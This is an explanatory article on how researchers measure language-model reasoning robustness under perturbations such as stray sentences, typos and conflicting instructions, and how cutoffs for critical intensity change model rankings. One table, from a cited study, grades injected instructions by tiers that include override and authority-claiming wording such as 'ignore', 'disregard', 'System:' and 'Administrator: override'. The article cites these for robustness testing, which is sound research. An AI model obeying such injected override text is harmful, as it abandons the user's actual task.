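# Robustness thresholds and safety margins for language-model reasoning

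## What is a perturbation, and how is its strength measured?

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and people increasingly use them for multi-step reasoning, such as solving a word problem or applying a set of rules to a case. A model that handles such a task well when the wording is clean may fail when someone adds irrelevant sentences, typing errors or an instruction that contradicts the task. Robustness research measures how strong these changes can become before the answers get worse. Researchers hope to establish a safety margin, like the one engineers leave between the load a bridge carries and the load that would break it. Studies that increase the strength of a change step by step mostly date from 2025 and 2026, and they do not yet use common terms or units.

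A perturbation is a controlled change that a researcher makes to a model's input to see whether performance changes. The first row below shows a slightly reworded problem from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that much of this research relies on. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) uses the problem as its running example. The other rows show one perturbation at three strengths, with the added text in italics.

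| Added sentences | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | Claire eats a three-egg omelette every morning. How many dozen eggs does she eat in four weeks? |
| One | Claire eats a three-egg omelette every morning. *Her brother owns 6 kites.* How many dozen eggs does she eat in four weeks? |
| Two | Claire eats a three-egg omelette every morning. *Her brother owns 6 kites. A bus ticket costs 2 dollars.* How many dozen eggs does she eat in four weeks? |
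| Three | Claire eats a three-egg omelette every morning. *Her brother owns 6 kites. A bus ticket costs 2 dollars. The library has 5 floors.* How many dozen eggs does she eat in four weeks? |

The answer is seven dozen in every row (3 eggs × 7 days × 4 weeks = 84). A model's answer to a single problem is only right or wrong, so researchers perturb many problems in the same way and count the correct answers. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this with GSM8K in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model for mathematics, answered 84.6% of the original problems correctly. Adding one stray sentence from another problem lowered its accuracy to 76.8%, adding two lowered it to 72.2%, and adding three lowered it to 66.3%.

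The 84.6% is the model's baseline accuracy, the share of unperturbed problems it answers correctly. The number of added sentences is the perturbation's intensity, meaning its strength on a stated scale. Plotting accuracy against intensity gives a degradation curve.

Baseline accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the model. Many models do better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer (a chain of thought). Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, gave 100 GSM8K problems to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It got 42% right when it answered directly and 90% with a chain of thought. When they swapped two neighbouring letters in a tenth of the words, the direct score fell by 2 points to 40%, and the chain-of-thought score fell by 20 points to 70%. Typing errors in a tenth of the words also lowered the average score of a newer model,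 GPT-5.4, more with its reasoning mode on (14.7 points) than off (9.3 points), in a test on four benchmarks with only 100 examples each.

The chain of thought can also change along with the input. Chatziveroglou and colleagues found that some of their perturbations led the model to answer step by step without being asked, so both the input and the method changed. Some researchers perturb the written steps themselves. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) describes a procedure that damages finished chains of thought by increasing amounts to test whether a quality score changes with the damage.

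Added sentences, typing errors and conflicting instructions are different types of perturbation, each with its own scale of intensity. The perturbation space is the set of all combinations of types and intensities. With two types, it is a plane. The clean problem is at the origin, and a problem with three stray sentences and misspellings in 10% of its words is a point away from both axes. Chatziveroglou and colleagues tested a combination of two types by adding remarks about Claire's active lifestyle to her problem and telling the model to put the name of a colour before every adjective. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, a study of seven families of perturbation, Golsefid (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly applied each type alone and at a single intensity, which is not enough to show how performance changes with intensity.

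### Changes to the answer, and changes by an adversary

A degradation curve makes sense only if the correct answer stays the same while the text around it changes. If the added sentence says that Claire skips her omelette on Sundays, the answer becomes six dozen. A model that still answers seven has made a different kind of mistake from one that is distracted by a sentence about a brother's kites. Researchers sometimes change the answer deliberately. Golsefid includes a family of tests that remove it, for example by leaving out a quantity that the solution needs, so that the correct response is to point out the gap. Such tests are worth running, but their scores measure how well a model refuses and should not be plotted on the same curve as calculation scores.

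Typing errors can leave a problem's meaning intact or change it. Zhu and colleagues define theirs as changes that preserve the intended meaning, which is fair for ordinary words, since anyone can read "omeltete". But swapping two digits can turn 15 into 51, which is also a valid number, and nothing in the text reveals the error. In 237 observations on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all with problems that the model had solved in clean form, the answer became wrong at a rate of 0.77 when letter-swapping hit a numeral and 0.33 when it did not. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a quantity appears only once and can't be recovered from the rest of the problem. That seems right, but it also means that some of these "failures" may be correct solutions to the altered problem. A study of reasoning would do better to leave numerals unchanged or report results for them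 separately.

Perturbations can be chosen at random or by searching for the most harmful one. Zhu and colleagues pick words at random, and they describe the resulting loss of accuracy as the loss to expect from ordinary typing. Older attack methods search for the edit that does the most harm. The two approaches can give very different results at the same intensity, because many different texts share that intensity. In a 50-word problem, there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five words to contain errors, even before counting the choice of letters. A model could answer correctly on 95% of those versions and still fail every time against an adversary who can find one of the rest. Accuracy reported at an intensity of "10% of words" therefore needs a note on whether it is an average over random versions or the result of a search for the worst one.

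Some tests imitate an adversary without searching for the perturbations that work best against the model. Chatziveroglou and colleagues wrote a handful of misleading sentences and had GPT-4o generate more. This gave them a fixed stock of about 20 sentences, which they drew on to append to problems. Because nobody tuned the sentences against the model being tested, the results are a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

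### Scales of intensity

The simplest way to measure a perturbation's strength is to count what was added, whether sentences, as with Claire, or irrelevant facts. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems in which this count is exact. Each problem starts as a graph in which the nodes are quantities and the links show which quantity depends on which. A program fixes the chain of calculations that leads to the answer, attaches between 1 and 15 further quantities outside that chain, and then turns the graph into sentences. The extra quantities cannot change the answer because no step in the chain uses them. A solution was scored as correct only if every step was correct. On problems with five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Scores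 fell more steeply on problems with more steps, so ten distractors do more harm on a long problem than on a short one.

*BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, controls the content of distractors a little more tightly by including exactly one number in each. Both models tested became less accurate as the number of distractors rose, and DeepSeek V3 lost more accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Flash when there were more than two distractors.

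A count of rules usually measures how hard the task is, whereas a count of irrelevant sentences measures how much a model has to ignore. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) concerns rules whose exceptions have exceptions of their own, and recent models' failures were concentrated on chains three levels deep. Every level in such a chain affects the right answer, so the number of levels measures the task's difficulty.

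Perturbation strength can also be measured in tokens, which are finer units than sentences. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model takes in as a single item. Chatziveroglou and colleagues filled up to 90% of each model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, with encyclopaedia pages, financial statements and news articles. The number of correct answers fell by 62.5% for GPT-4o, by 42.9% for the much smaller Gemma-2-9B and by 3.6% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These figures are not a fair basis for ranking the models, because the amount of added text depends on the size of the window. Filling 90% of an 8,000-token window takes 7,200 tokens, while filling 90% of a 128,000-token window takes 115,200. The prompt also introduced the extra text as context that the model "may find useful", so the perturbation included a misleading hint as well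 as added length.

The strength of typing errors is naturally measured by the share of text they affect. Zhu and colleagues changed one character in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words. Averaged over four small models and four benchmarks, accuracy fell from 0.74 on clean text to below 0.40 at the highest rate. Inserting filler such as "um" and "you know" at the same rates barely changed accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.845 on clean problems, and at the 30% rate it scored 0.840 with filler and 0.163 with swapped letters.

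Their explanation is that a misspelling breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar fragments. Their own controls show that the amount of fragmentation, the scale this explanation suggests, does not rank perturbations correctly by harm either. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B and 100 problems per condition, errors typical of text-scanning software produced about three times as much fragmentation as swapped letters (0.154 against 0.048). Yet GSM8K accuracy was 0.93 with the scanning errors and 0.79 with swapped letters, compared with 0.95 on clean text.

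The effect of a perturbation also depends on its location. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues scrambled letters either in the part of a problem that the solution needs or in an irrelevant sentence of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points in the first case and 2.5 points in the second.

Contradictory instructions have no obvious unit at all, so researchers rate them. Golsefid uses five tiers of explicitness, and the strongest directive in the added text sets the tier:

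| Tier | Kind of directive | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild suggestion | "perhaps", "consider" |
| 2 | Hint at a wrong operation | |
| 3 | Explicit override | "ignore", "disregard" |
| 4 | Command that claims authority | "System:", "you must" |
| 5 | Attack that claims a higher rank | "Administrator:", "override" |

This is an ordinal scale. It ranks the tiers but doesn't define the distances between them, so tier 4 can't be called twice as strong as tier 2. Golsefid converts the tiers to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which makes them look evenly spaced, though nobody has shown that they are.

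Even the order of levels on a strength scale can be an unreliable guide to difficulty. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) sorts wording changes into polite, random and toxic groups and grades the toxic ones by severity. Accuracy fell as toxicity rose in only four of seven models, and random changes lowered accuracy more than mildly toxic ones did in six of the seven. Random changes lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 6.9% relative to its baseline.

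Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and perturb the vectors, or lists of numbers, into which the model converts its tokens. They add random noise to these vectors and measure the intensity as the length of the noise vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This scale is the most precise but the hardest to connect with deployment, since no one can say how many typing errors are equivalent to noise of a given length.

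### The surface-change score

A single measure for every kind of textual change would make types easier to compare. Golsefid calculates one as follows:

surface-change score = 1 − 2M/T

Here M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and perturbed texts. Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score 1.

Suppose a problem has 100 characters, about the length of Claire's, and 100 irrelevant characters are added. All 100 original characters still match, so M is 100. The combined length of the original and altered problems is 100 + 200 = 300. The score is 1 − (2 × 100)/300, or about 0.33.

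Suppose a 100-character version of the problem includes the remark that Claire does not eat eggs on Sundays. Deleting "not " (three letters and a space) leaves 96 matching characters and a combined length of 100 + 96 = 196, so the score is 1 − 192/196, or 0.02. By this measure the deletion is about a sixteenth as strong as the padding. But the deletion reverses the remark and changes the answer from six dozen to seven, while the padding does not change the answer.

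Even when the only change is padding, the score also doesn't rise in proportion to the amount added, and it depends on the length of the original problem. Adding n characters to a problem of L characters gives a score of n/(2L + n). For a 100-character problem, adding 100 characters gives 0.33, adding 200 gives 0.50, and adding 900 gives 0.82. Adding 100 characters to a 300-character problem gives 0.14. A plot of accuracy against this score will therefore have a different shape from a plot of the same results against the number of added sentences.

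Golsefid computes the ratio 2M/T with a standard tool whose result can depend on which text comes first, according to Python's *difflib* documentation. For example, comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. The tool does not look for the smallest set of edits. By default, it also ignores very common characters when a text has at least 200 characters, which in English prose means ignoring most of the alphabet. The padded problem above has exactly 200 characters, so the program may find fewer matches than a person counting by hand and return a score above 0.33. This default can be turned off, but Golsefid's printed formula does not do so.

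The score is still useful because it takes little computation and anyone with the same software and settings can reproduce it. Golsefid chose a surface measure for that reason and left meaning to separate checks, which should reject the version without its "not". The score measures only how much of the text changed, so researchers still have to measure how hard the change is for a model.

### Equal counts and unequal stress

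The clearest evidence that equal intensity can mean unequal stress comes from Sun and colleagues. They tested 13 models on GSM8K at five levels, inserting one, two or three irrelevant sentences, then as many as the problem already had (N), then twice as many (2N). They ran the whole ladder twice. One version used 20 plain factual statements without numbers, written with GPT-4's help. The other used sentences from other GSM8K problems, which typically contain numbers. Five of the models, all from 2024 or 2025, show the range (accuracy in %):

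| Model | Original | One sentence, no numbers | One sentence, with numbers | 2N sentences, no numbers | 2N sentences, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 |

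For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one sentence with numbers lowered accuracy more than twice as much as a 2N load of plain facts. The same ordering holds for nine of the 13 models, though in several the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The strongest models lost only a few points on these easy problems. On AIME25, which consists of competition problems, o3's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 80.7% under the heaviest load with numbers and to 84.7% under the heaviest load without them.

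Sun and colleagues conclude that the models are extremely sensitive to numerical information. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because the two pools of sentences differ in more than their digits. A plain fact about chemistry makes sense on its own, whereas a sentence from another word problem introduces a new character and an incomplete story, and sounds like part of an exercise. The procedure can take any sentence except the last from the donor problem, and one of the published examples, about a girl helping at her mother's office, contains no number. Isolating the effect of numbers would require inserting the same sentences with and without their figures. The comparison still shows that the number of inserted sentences does not by itself determine how much stress a model is under.

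For very short problems, the fourth level (N) is weaker than the third, although it is meant to be stronger. Claire's problem has two sentences, so the fourth level adds two sentences and the third adds three.

### Meaning checks, and requested against measured strength

Generated tests need checking because an inserted sentence can change how a problem reads. In one problem, Rosie runs for three hours at one speed and then more slowly, and the question is how far she gets in seven hours (50 miles). The inserted sentence, "Jennie is helping at her mom's office", comes just before the one that begins "After that, she runs", so "she" most naturally refers to Jennie. Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated a distance for Jennie, 35 miles, and Sun and colleagues counted it as wrong. In another of their examples, a sentence about a tree that costs $90 to plant precedes a list of pastries, and the question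 asks for the total cost. Qwen2.5-Math-7B included the tree, and they counted that as an error too, though a person could easily have done the same.

Accidents like these make the accuracy curve fall more steeply than it should. Suppose each inserted sentence has a 2% chance of changing what the problem asks. With one inserted sentence, 2% of the tests are faulty. With ten, about 18% are faulty (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Even a perfect reasoner would appear to get steadily worse as more sentences were added.

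Yang and colleagues avoid this by construction, but their templated prose is stiff. Golsefid has a language model write the perturbed problems and then filters them. An automatic check confirms that the quantities needed for the answer are still present. For most families of perturbations, a language model then judges whether the new text still implies the old one, and another language-model judge checks whether the added material is irrelevant or conflicts with the task, as intended. Of 5,673 candidates, 1,200 failed at least one check. This rejection rate of about one in five suggests that unfiltered tests would be risky to rely on, even if some candidates failed for reasons other than a change in meaning. Golsefid acknowledges that nobody has yet compared the language models' judgments with human ones.

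Another difficulty with the filtered tests is that a generator does not always produce the strength requested. A model told to paraphrase a problem aggressively may change only a few words. If the researcher labels the result with the requested level, the strong end of the curve will include weak tests, making the model under test look more robust than it is. Golsefid instead measures each finished text and labels it with the measured level, so a problem requested at level 3 may count as level 2. These labels are only as reliable as the measure, which for most families is the surface-change score.

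Simple programs can also fail to make the intended change. Unless it checks for identical letters, a program that swaps letters may swap the two e's in "three", which leaves the word unchanged. In short problems, different error rates can have the same effect. Claire's problem has 17 words, so an error rate of 5% means changing 0.85 of a word and a rate of 10% means changing 1.7. Depending on how the program rounds, both rates can produce the same single typing error.

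## What does a high or low critical intensity mean?

Whole degradation curves are awkward to compare across many models, so researchers often reduce each curve to one number, the intensity at which accuracy becomes too low. They first choose a cutoff, the accuracy below which they count performance as degraded. The critical intensity is the lowest intensity at which accuracy falls below that cutoff:

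critical intensity = min{x : acc(x) < c}

Here acc(x) is the accuracy at intensity x, and c is the cutoff. A high critical intensity means that accuracy stays above the cutoff under a lot of perturbation. A low one means that a little perturbation pushes accuracy below the cutoff.

The critical intensity depends on the cutoff, c. In Sun and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct scored 84.6% with no stray sentences, and 76.8%, 72.2% and 66.3% with one, two and three. If c is 80% of the model's baseline, or 67.7%, the critical intensity is three sentences. If c is an absolute 75%, it is two sentences. If c is an absolute 95%, it is zero, because the model scores below the cutoff even with no stray sentences.

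Researchers test only some intensities, so in practice the critical intensity is the first tested level at which the model fails. If a model passes at 10 sentences and fails at 20, the true threshold could be anywhere between them. Some researchers instead report the last level at which the model passes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses both conventions in studying how many simple steps a model can carry out without a mistake. Its general definition uses the first step at which accuracy drops below a chosen rate, but one of its experiments looks for the largest number of steps that a model completes with at least 80% accuracy. When the tested levels are far apart, the two conventions can give very different numbers for the same curve.

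### Cutoffs in use

The strictest common cutoff is an absolute 95%. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses it to count how many word-replacement rules a model can follow at once, and GPT-4o mini can follow about 37 or 38. The 95% applies to each replacement, not to the whole answer. If mistakes were independent, a text with 20 replacements would be entirely correct only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Anyone reporting a cutoff therefore needs to say what counts as one success.

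Golsefid sets the cutoff at 80% of each model's own baseline, so that models of different ability can be compared by how much of their baseline they lose. An absolute cutoff would mix how good a model was to begin with and how well it withstands the perturbation. The relative cutoff has a drawback, which the example below shows.

Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Collapses*, use an absolute threshold of 50% accuracy, which they describe as the point where a model stops being minimally useful. That score is far above chance when the answer can be any number, but no better than chance on true-or-false questions.

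Pharmacologists usually look for the dose that produces half of the maximum effect. More generally, the effective dose for p% produces p% of the maximum effect, and *Optimal designs for identifying effective doses in drug combination studies* (2025) notes that this dose is unique if the curve is strictly increasing. For a model, the maximum effect is the drop from baseline accuracy to the level where accuracy stops falling. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 90% to the guessing rate of 25%, half of the effect is reached at 57.5%; if it falls to zero, half is reached at 45%. A cutoff defined this way doesn't show how large the effect is. A model whose accuracy falls from 97% to 93% and stays there also has a half-effect dose, where its accuracy is 95%, though most users would never notice the loss.

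The name "half-effect dose" can also refer to a fixed 50%. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed GPT-4o mini its own output, inserted some text partway through, and checked whether the run ended in a different group of outputs than an undisturbed run did. His half-effect dose is the dose at which this happens in half of the runs. The share levels off near 67%, so 50% is well over half of the maximum if the effect is measured from zero. But two undisturbed runs end differently about 35% of the time by chance. Halfway between that floor and the maximum is 51%, so the two definitions happen to agree closely when the effect is measured from the floor.

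### Two models that change places

Suppose that two models' accuracy under x added sentences follows the curve

acc(x) = a/(1 + (x/m)^h)

Here a is the baseline accuracy, m is the intensity at which half of the baseline is left, and h sets how steep the fall is. The formula is a falling version of the Hill function, a standard curve in pharmacology, for which *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025) gives the corresponding parameters. Model A has a = 0.98, m = 20 and h = 2. Model B has a = 0.90, m = 16 and h = 8. Their accuracies, in %, are:

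| Added sentences | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 92 | 78 | 63 | 49 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 88 | 56 | 13 |

To find where accuracy reaches a fraction f of baseline, set acc(x) equal to fa. The baseline cancels, which leaves

x = m(1/f − 1)^(1/h)

At 80% of baseline, 1/f − 1 is 0.25, so model A's critical intensity is 20 × 0.25^(1/2) = 10 and model B's is 16 × 0.25^(1/8), or about 13.5. At 50% of baseline, 1/f − 1 is 1, so each model's critical intensity equals m, which is 20 for A and 16 for B. For an absolute cutoff c, a/c replaces 1/f.

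| Cutoff | Model A | Model B | Apparently more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute 95% | 3.6 | 0 (below the cutoff on clean problems) | A |
| 80% of baseline | 10 | 13.5 | B |
| Absolute 50% | 19.6 | 15.6 | A |
| Half of the maximum effect (here, 50% of baseline) | 20 | 16 | A |

Model B ranks higher for any cutoff above about 64% of baseline, and model A ranks higher for any cutoff below that. Both rankings are correct. A is more accurate up to about 6 added sentences and beyond about 14, while B is more accurate in between. B is therefore the better choice if users typically add ten sentences, and A is better if they add either two or twenty.

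The steepness also determines how much accuracy a user loses by going past the critical intensity. With this formula, the intensity that halves accuracy is 4^(1/h) times the intensity that lowers it to 80% of baseline. That factor is 2 for A and 1.19 for B. If the number of added sentences rises from 13 to 20, A's accuracy falls from 69% to 49%, and B's falls from 76% to 13%. Critical intensities at two different cutoffs are enough to show this difference, which is a good reason to report at least two.

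Models can swap ranks like this only if their curves have different shapes. Sinha and colleagues consider a model that gets every step right with the same probability p and never corrects a mistake. Such a model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For p = 0.99, this is 69 steps at 50% and 22 at 80%. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 80% divides every such model's result by about 3.1, so the ranking stays the same. In their experiments, however, accuracy per step declined as the task went on, at least for models that answered without a chain of thought, so real curves may not follow this pattern.

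Rankings have also changed with the cutoff in real measurements, although the published cases involve harder tasks rather than perturbations. In *GSM-Infinite*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems that need increasing numbers of operations and recorded where each model's accuracy first fell below 50% and below 10%. Two models from 2024 switched order on the hardest set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below 50% at 26 operations and QwQ-32B-preview at 21, but Claude fell below 10% at 40 operations and QwQ at 50. All the reported values above 30 are multiples of five, so 40 and 50 may be only a level or two apart.

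A newer case comes from METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete. METR expresses the length as the time a human expert would need, and the "50% time horizon" is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, this value comes from a logistic curve fitted to success against the logarithm of task length, which is the formula above with a = 1. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about 289 minutes, compared with 162 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But its 80% horizon is only 27 minutes, compared with 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong page that quotes METR. METR attributes this to Opus 4.5's flatter curve. The uncertainty is large, however. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon is 75 to 350 minutes, which includes Opus 4.5's 289. The estimates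 also depend on the statistical assumptions behind the curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons, and they often raise the 80% ones.

Zhou and colleagues rank their models by the area under the curve, adding up accuracy over all operation counts until it drops below 5%. This replaces the choice of a cutoff with the choice of a range, which can change the ranking. Between 0 and 15 added sentences, model B averages 85% and model A 84%. Between 0 and 20, A averages 77% and B 72%.

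### What belongs with the number

A relative cutoff can make a weak model look more robust than it is, because a lower baseline produces a lower cutoff. Model B answers 72% of problems correctly at its critical intensity of 13.5, while model A answers 78% correctly at its own. In Golsefid's study, o4-mini had a baseline of 98.0% and a cutoff of 78.4%, while the small open model phi4-mini had a baseline of 72.3% and a cutoff of 57.8%. Phi4-mini's score on clean problems was therefore already below o4-mini's cutoff. A model that scores 30% on clean problems and 25% under any amount of perturbation would never fall below 80% of its baseline, so it would look perfectly robust while getting three-quarters of the perturbed problems wrong. A relative critical intensity is hard to interpret unless the baseline is reported with it.

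A critical intensity depends on the task as much as on the model. When every word in the text was due for replacement, GPT-4o mini's limit in Kutomanov's test fell by half, to about 18 or 19 rules, at the same 95% cutoff. The software around the model can matter too. In Kaplanski's experiments, when the loop kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, inserted text of up to 400 tokens permanently moved it out of its original group of outputs in at most about 36% of runs. When the loop kept the full history, the share crossed 50% at about 400 tokens.

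Differences between critical intensities also depend on the scale. Model B's 13.5 sentences are 35% more than model A's 10. If each sentence has 50 characters and the original problem has 100, the same two intensities are 0.77 and 0.71 on the surface-change score, a difference of 8%. B is ahead on both scales, but it is "a third more robust" only when intensity is counted in sentences. A critical intensity can change with the model, task, perturbation type, scale or cutoff, so "robust up to level 3" means very little unless these are specified.

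### Curves that start below the cutoff

The formula always gives a number when a model fails at the lowest tested level, but that number may only reflect where the testing began. The collapse-depth study by Ikramullah and colleagues, a two-page student abstract at the AAAI conference, shows how misleading this can be. It tested GPT-5 and four open models on two kinds of puzzle. CLUTRR asks how two people in a story are related, and ProofWriter asks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The intensity was the number of inference steps a puzzle needs, 2 to 6 for CLUTRR and 1 to 5 for ProofWriter, so it measured difficulty, not perturbation. Each set had 100 items balanced across depths, or 20 per depth. The models received each item with a direct prompt, which asked only for the answer, and with a reasoning prompt, which allowed intermediate steps. The collapse depth is the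 first depth with accuracy below 50%.

These are the ProofWriter results (accuracy in %, direct prompt / reasoning prompt):

| Model | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Collapse depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 / 20 | 80 / 10 | 90 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 50 | 60 / 50 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30 / 20 | 40 / 40 | 30 / 40 | 60 / 50 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 |
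| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 |

On CLUTRR, all five models had a collapse depth of 2. Ikramullah and colleagues conclude that reasoning prompts bring small gains on shallow problems that collapse as depth grows. The collapse depths are weak evidence for this. Nine of the ten values across CLUTRR and ProofWriter are the shallowest depth tested, so the model was below 50% from the start and no collapse was observed. GPT-5 has the same two values as DeepSeek-32B, which scored zero throughout the table. GPT-5's value of 1 on ProofWriter is consistent with its 20% accuracy at depth one with the reasoning prompt, but with direct prompts its accuracy rose from 60% at depth two to 90% at depth four.

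Blind guessing among a few possible answers would get some right, so a score of zero at every depth suggests that the models gave answers in a form the scoring did not recognise. The same may be true of GPT-5 with the reasoning prompt. Either way, a value like this should be reported as "below the cutoff at the lowest level tested", along with the accuracy at that level.

### Curves that never cross, or cross repeatedly

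At the other end, a model may stay above the cutoff at every level tested. Zhou and colleagues handle this well by giving DeepSeek-R1's value as ">130", since its accuracy had not fallen below 10% at the highest operation count they tried. Golsefid leaves the critical intensity undefined and prints a dash, which is accurate but easy to mistake for a missing result. With five levels, ">5" would be clearer.

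Critical intensities known only as lower bounds, such as "more than 5", are hard to average. Suppose three models have critical intensities of 2, 4 and more than 5. Leaving out the third removes the most robust model and gives a mean of 3, but the true mean must be above 11/3 (about 3.67), which is the mean if the third value is exactly 5. The median is a better summary here because it is 4 whatever the third value is.

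When a critical intensity is reported with a ">", there may be no crossing at higher intensities either. In Kaplanski's loops with limited memory, at every dose from 5 to 400 tokens, about 16% of runs moved to a new group of outputs and stayed there. Reporting "more than 400 tokens" would be true, but reporting that the curve is flat at 16% is more informative.

Some curves cross the cutoff several times. LLaMA-3.1-8B's direct scores on ProofWriter were below 50% at depth two, at 50% at depth three, below it again at depth four and above it at depth five. The formula gives depth two as the collapse depth and ignores the later recovery. With so few items, chance alone can easily produce a pattern like this. A model whose true accuracy was 60% at all five depths would have about a 13% chance of scoring below 50% on any one set of 20 items, and about a 49% chance of doing so at least once in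 five sets. The formula would then give it a collapse depth even though its true accuracy never fell. Requiring two consecutive levels below the cutoff would prevent many of these false alarms.

Other repeated crossings come from the way an experiment is set up. With full history, the share of Kaplanski's runs that moved to a new group and stayed there was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. Much of the dip at 2,000 tokens depended on when he took the measurement. When he ran the loops for another 50 steps, it shrank from 14 points to 4, and the remaining difference was compatible with zero. A ladder whose levels are out of order, like Sun and colleagues' for very short problems, can also produce repeated crossings.

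If a dip remains after these checks, the first crossing is the right number to use for safety, because the model fails there. The report should still list the ranges that pass and fail. A search that jumps between levels would miss these ranges. Sinha and colleagues used a binary search, which tries a middle value and then discards half of the remaining range, to find the longest task at which a model keeps 80% accuracy. This saves many tests and gives the right answer if accuracy only falls as tasks get longer. On a curve with a dip, it may return any of the crossings.

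### Who should choose the cutoff?

The cutoffs above are mostly conventions. Golsefid calls 80% a moderate-failure threshold, and Sinha and colleagues take their default of 50% from METR's work. Conventions are fine for comparing models in research, but they are no basis for deciding whether to use a model.

The harm from a mistake is a better basis for choosing an accuracy cutoff. Suppose a correct answer has value g, a wrong one does harm l, and not using the model has value zero. Using the model is then worthwhile when its accuracy is above l/(g + l). The cutoff is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, 80% if it does four times as much, and 95% if it does nineteen times as much. A pupil checking homework and a pharmacist checking a dose could therefore reasonably apply different cutoffs to the same model. These cutoffs are absolute rather than relative to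 the model's original accuracy, because a wrong answer from a weak model does just as much harm.

The alternative to a model is often a person, who also makes mistakes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes setting the cutoff at human reliability, which varies with task length. On this measure, the length of task that models can handle doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months at a fixed 50% cutoff over the same period. In a discussion under *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper*, one commenter similarly objects to a 95% cutoff because people don't usually aim for such high reliability. To apply the idea to perturbations, researchers would have to give people the same padded and misspelled problems. This seems worth doing because a human score would also expose problems that the perturbation has made unanswerable.

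Whoever is responsible for the consequences should choose the cutoff. This is usually the organisation deploying the model, or a regulator where mistakes harm other people. The model's developer should not choose it after seeing the results, because model A's developer could truthfully advertise the higher critical intensity at 50% of baseline, and model B's developer could do the same at 80%. Fixing the cutoff before testing prevents this. Researchers who don't know how others will use a model can publish the accuracy and the number of tests at every level, so that readers can apply their own cutoffs. Very strict cutoffs will need much larger tests than most of these studies ran, because with 100 problems per level, a single wrong answer lowers accuracy from 100% to 99%.

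## Does reasoning fail suddenly or gradually?

In the previous section's invented example, model A loses accuracy gradually as sentences are added, while model B keeps most of its accuracy at first and then loses it quickly. Researchers report both patterns in real models. Irrelevant sentences mostly cause a gradual loss, but the best-known reports of sudden failure come from experiments that make the problem itself harder, such as by adding a disk to a puzzle or a rule to an argument. These additions change the solution, so the experiments vary complexity rather than perturbation, though some of their lessons also apply to perturbation.

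### Puzzles of increasing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that can grow one piece at a time.

| Puzzle | What grows | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks (n) to move from one peg to another | At least 2ⁿ − 1, so 31 for five disks and 255 for eight |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour (n), which swap sides | At least (n + 1)² − 1, so 24 for four |
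| River Crossing | Pairs of actors and agents, who share a small boat | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks to restack in a new order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

In the Tower of Hanoi, a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

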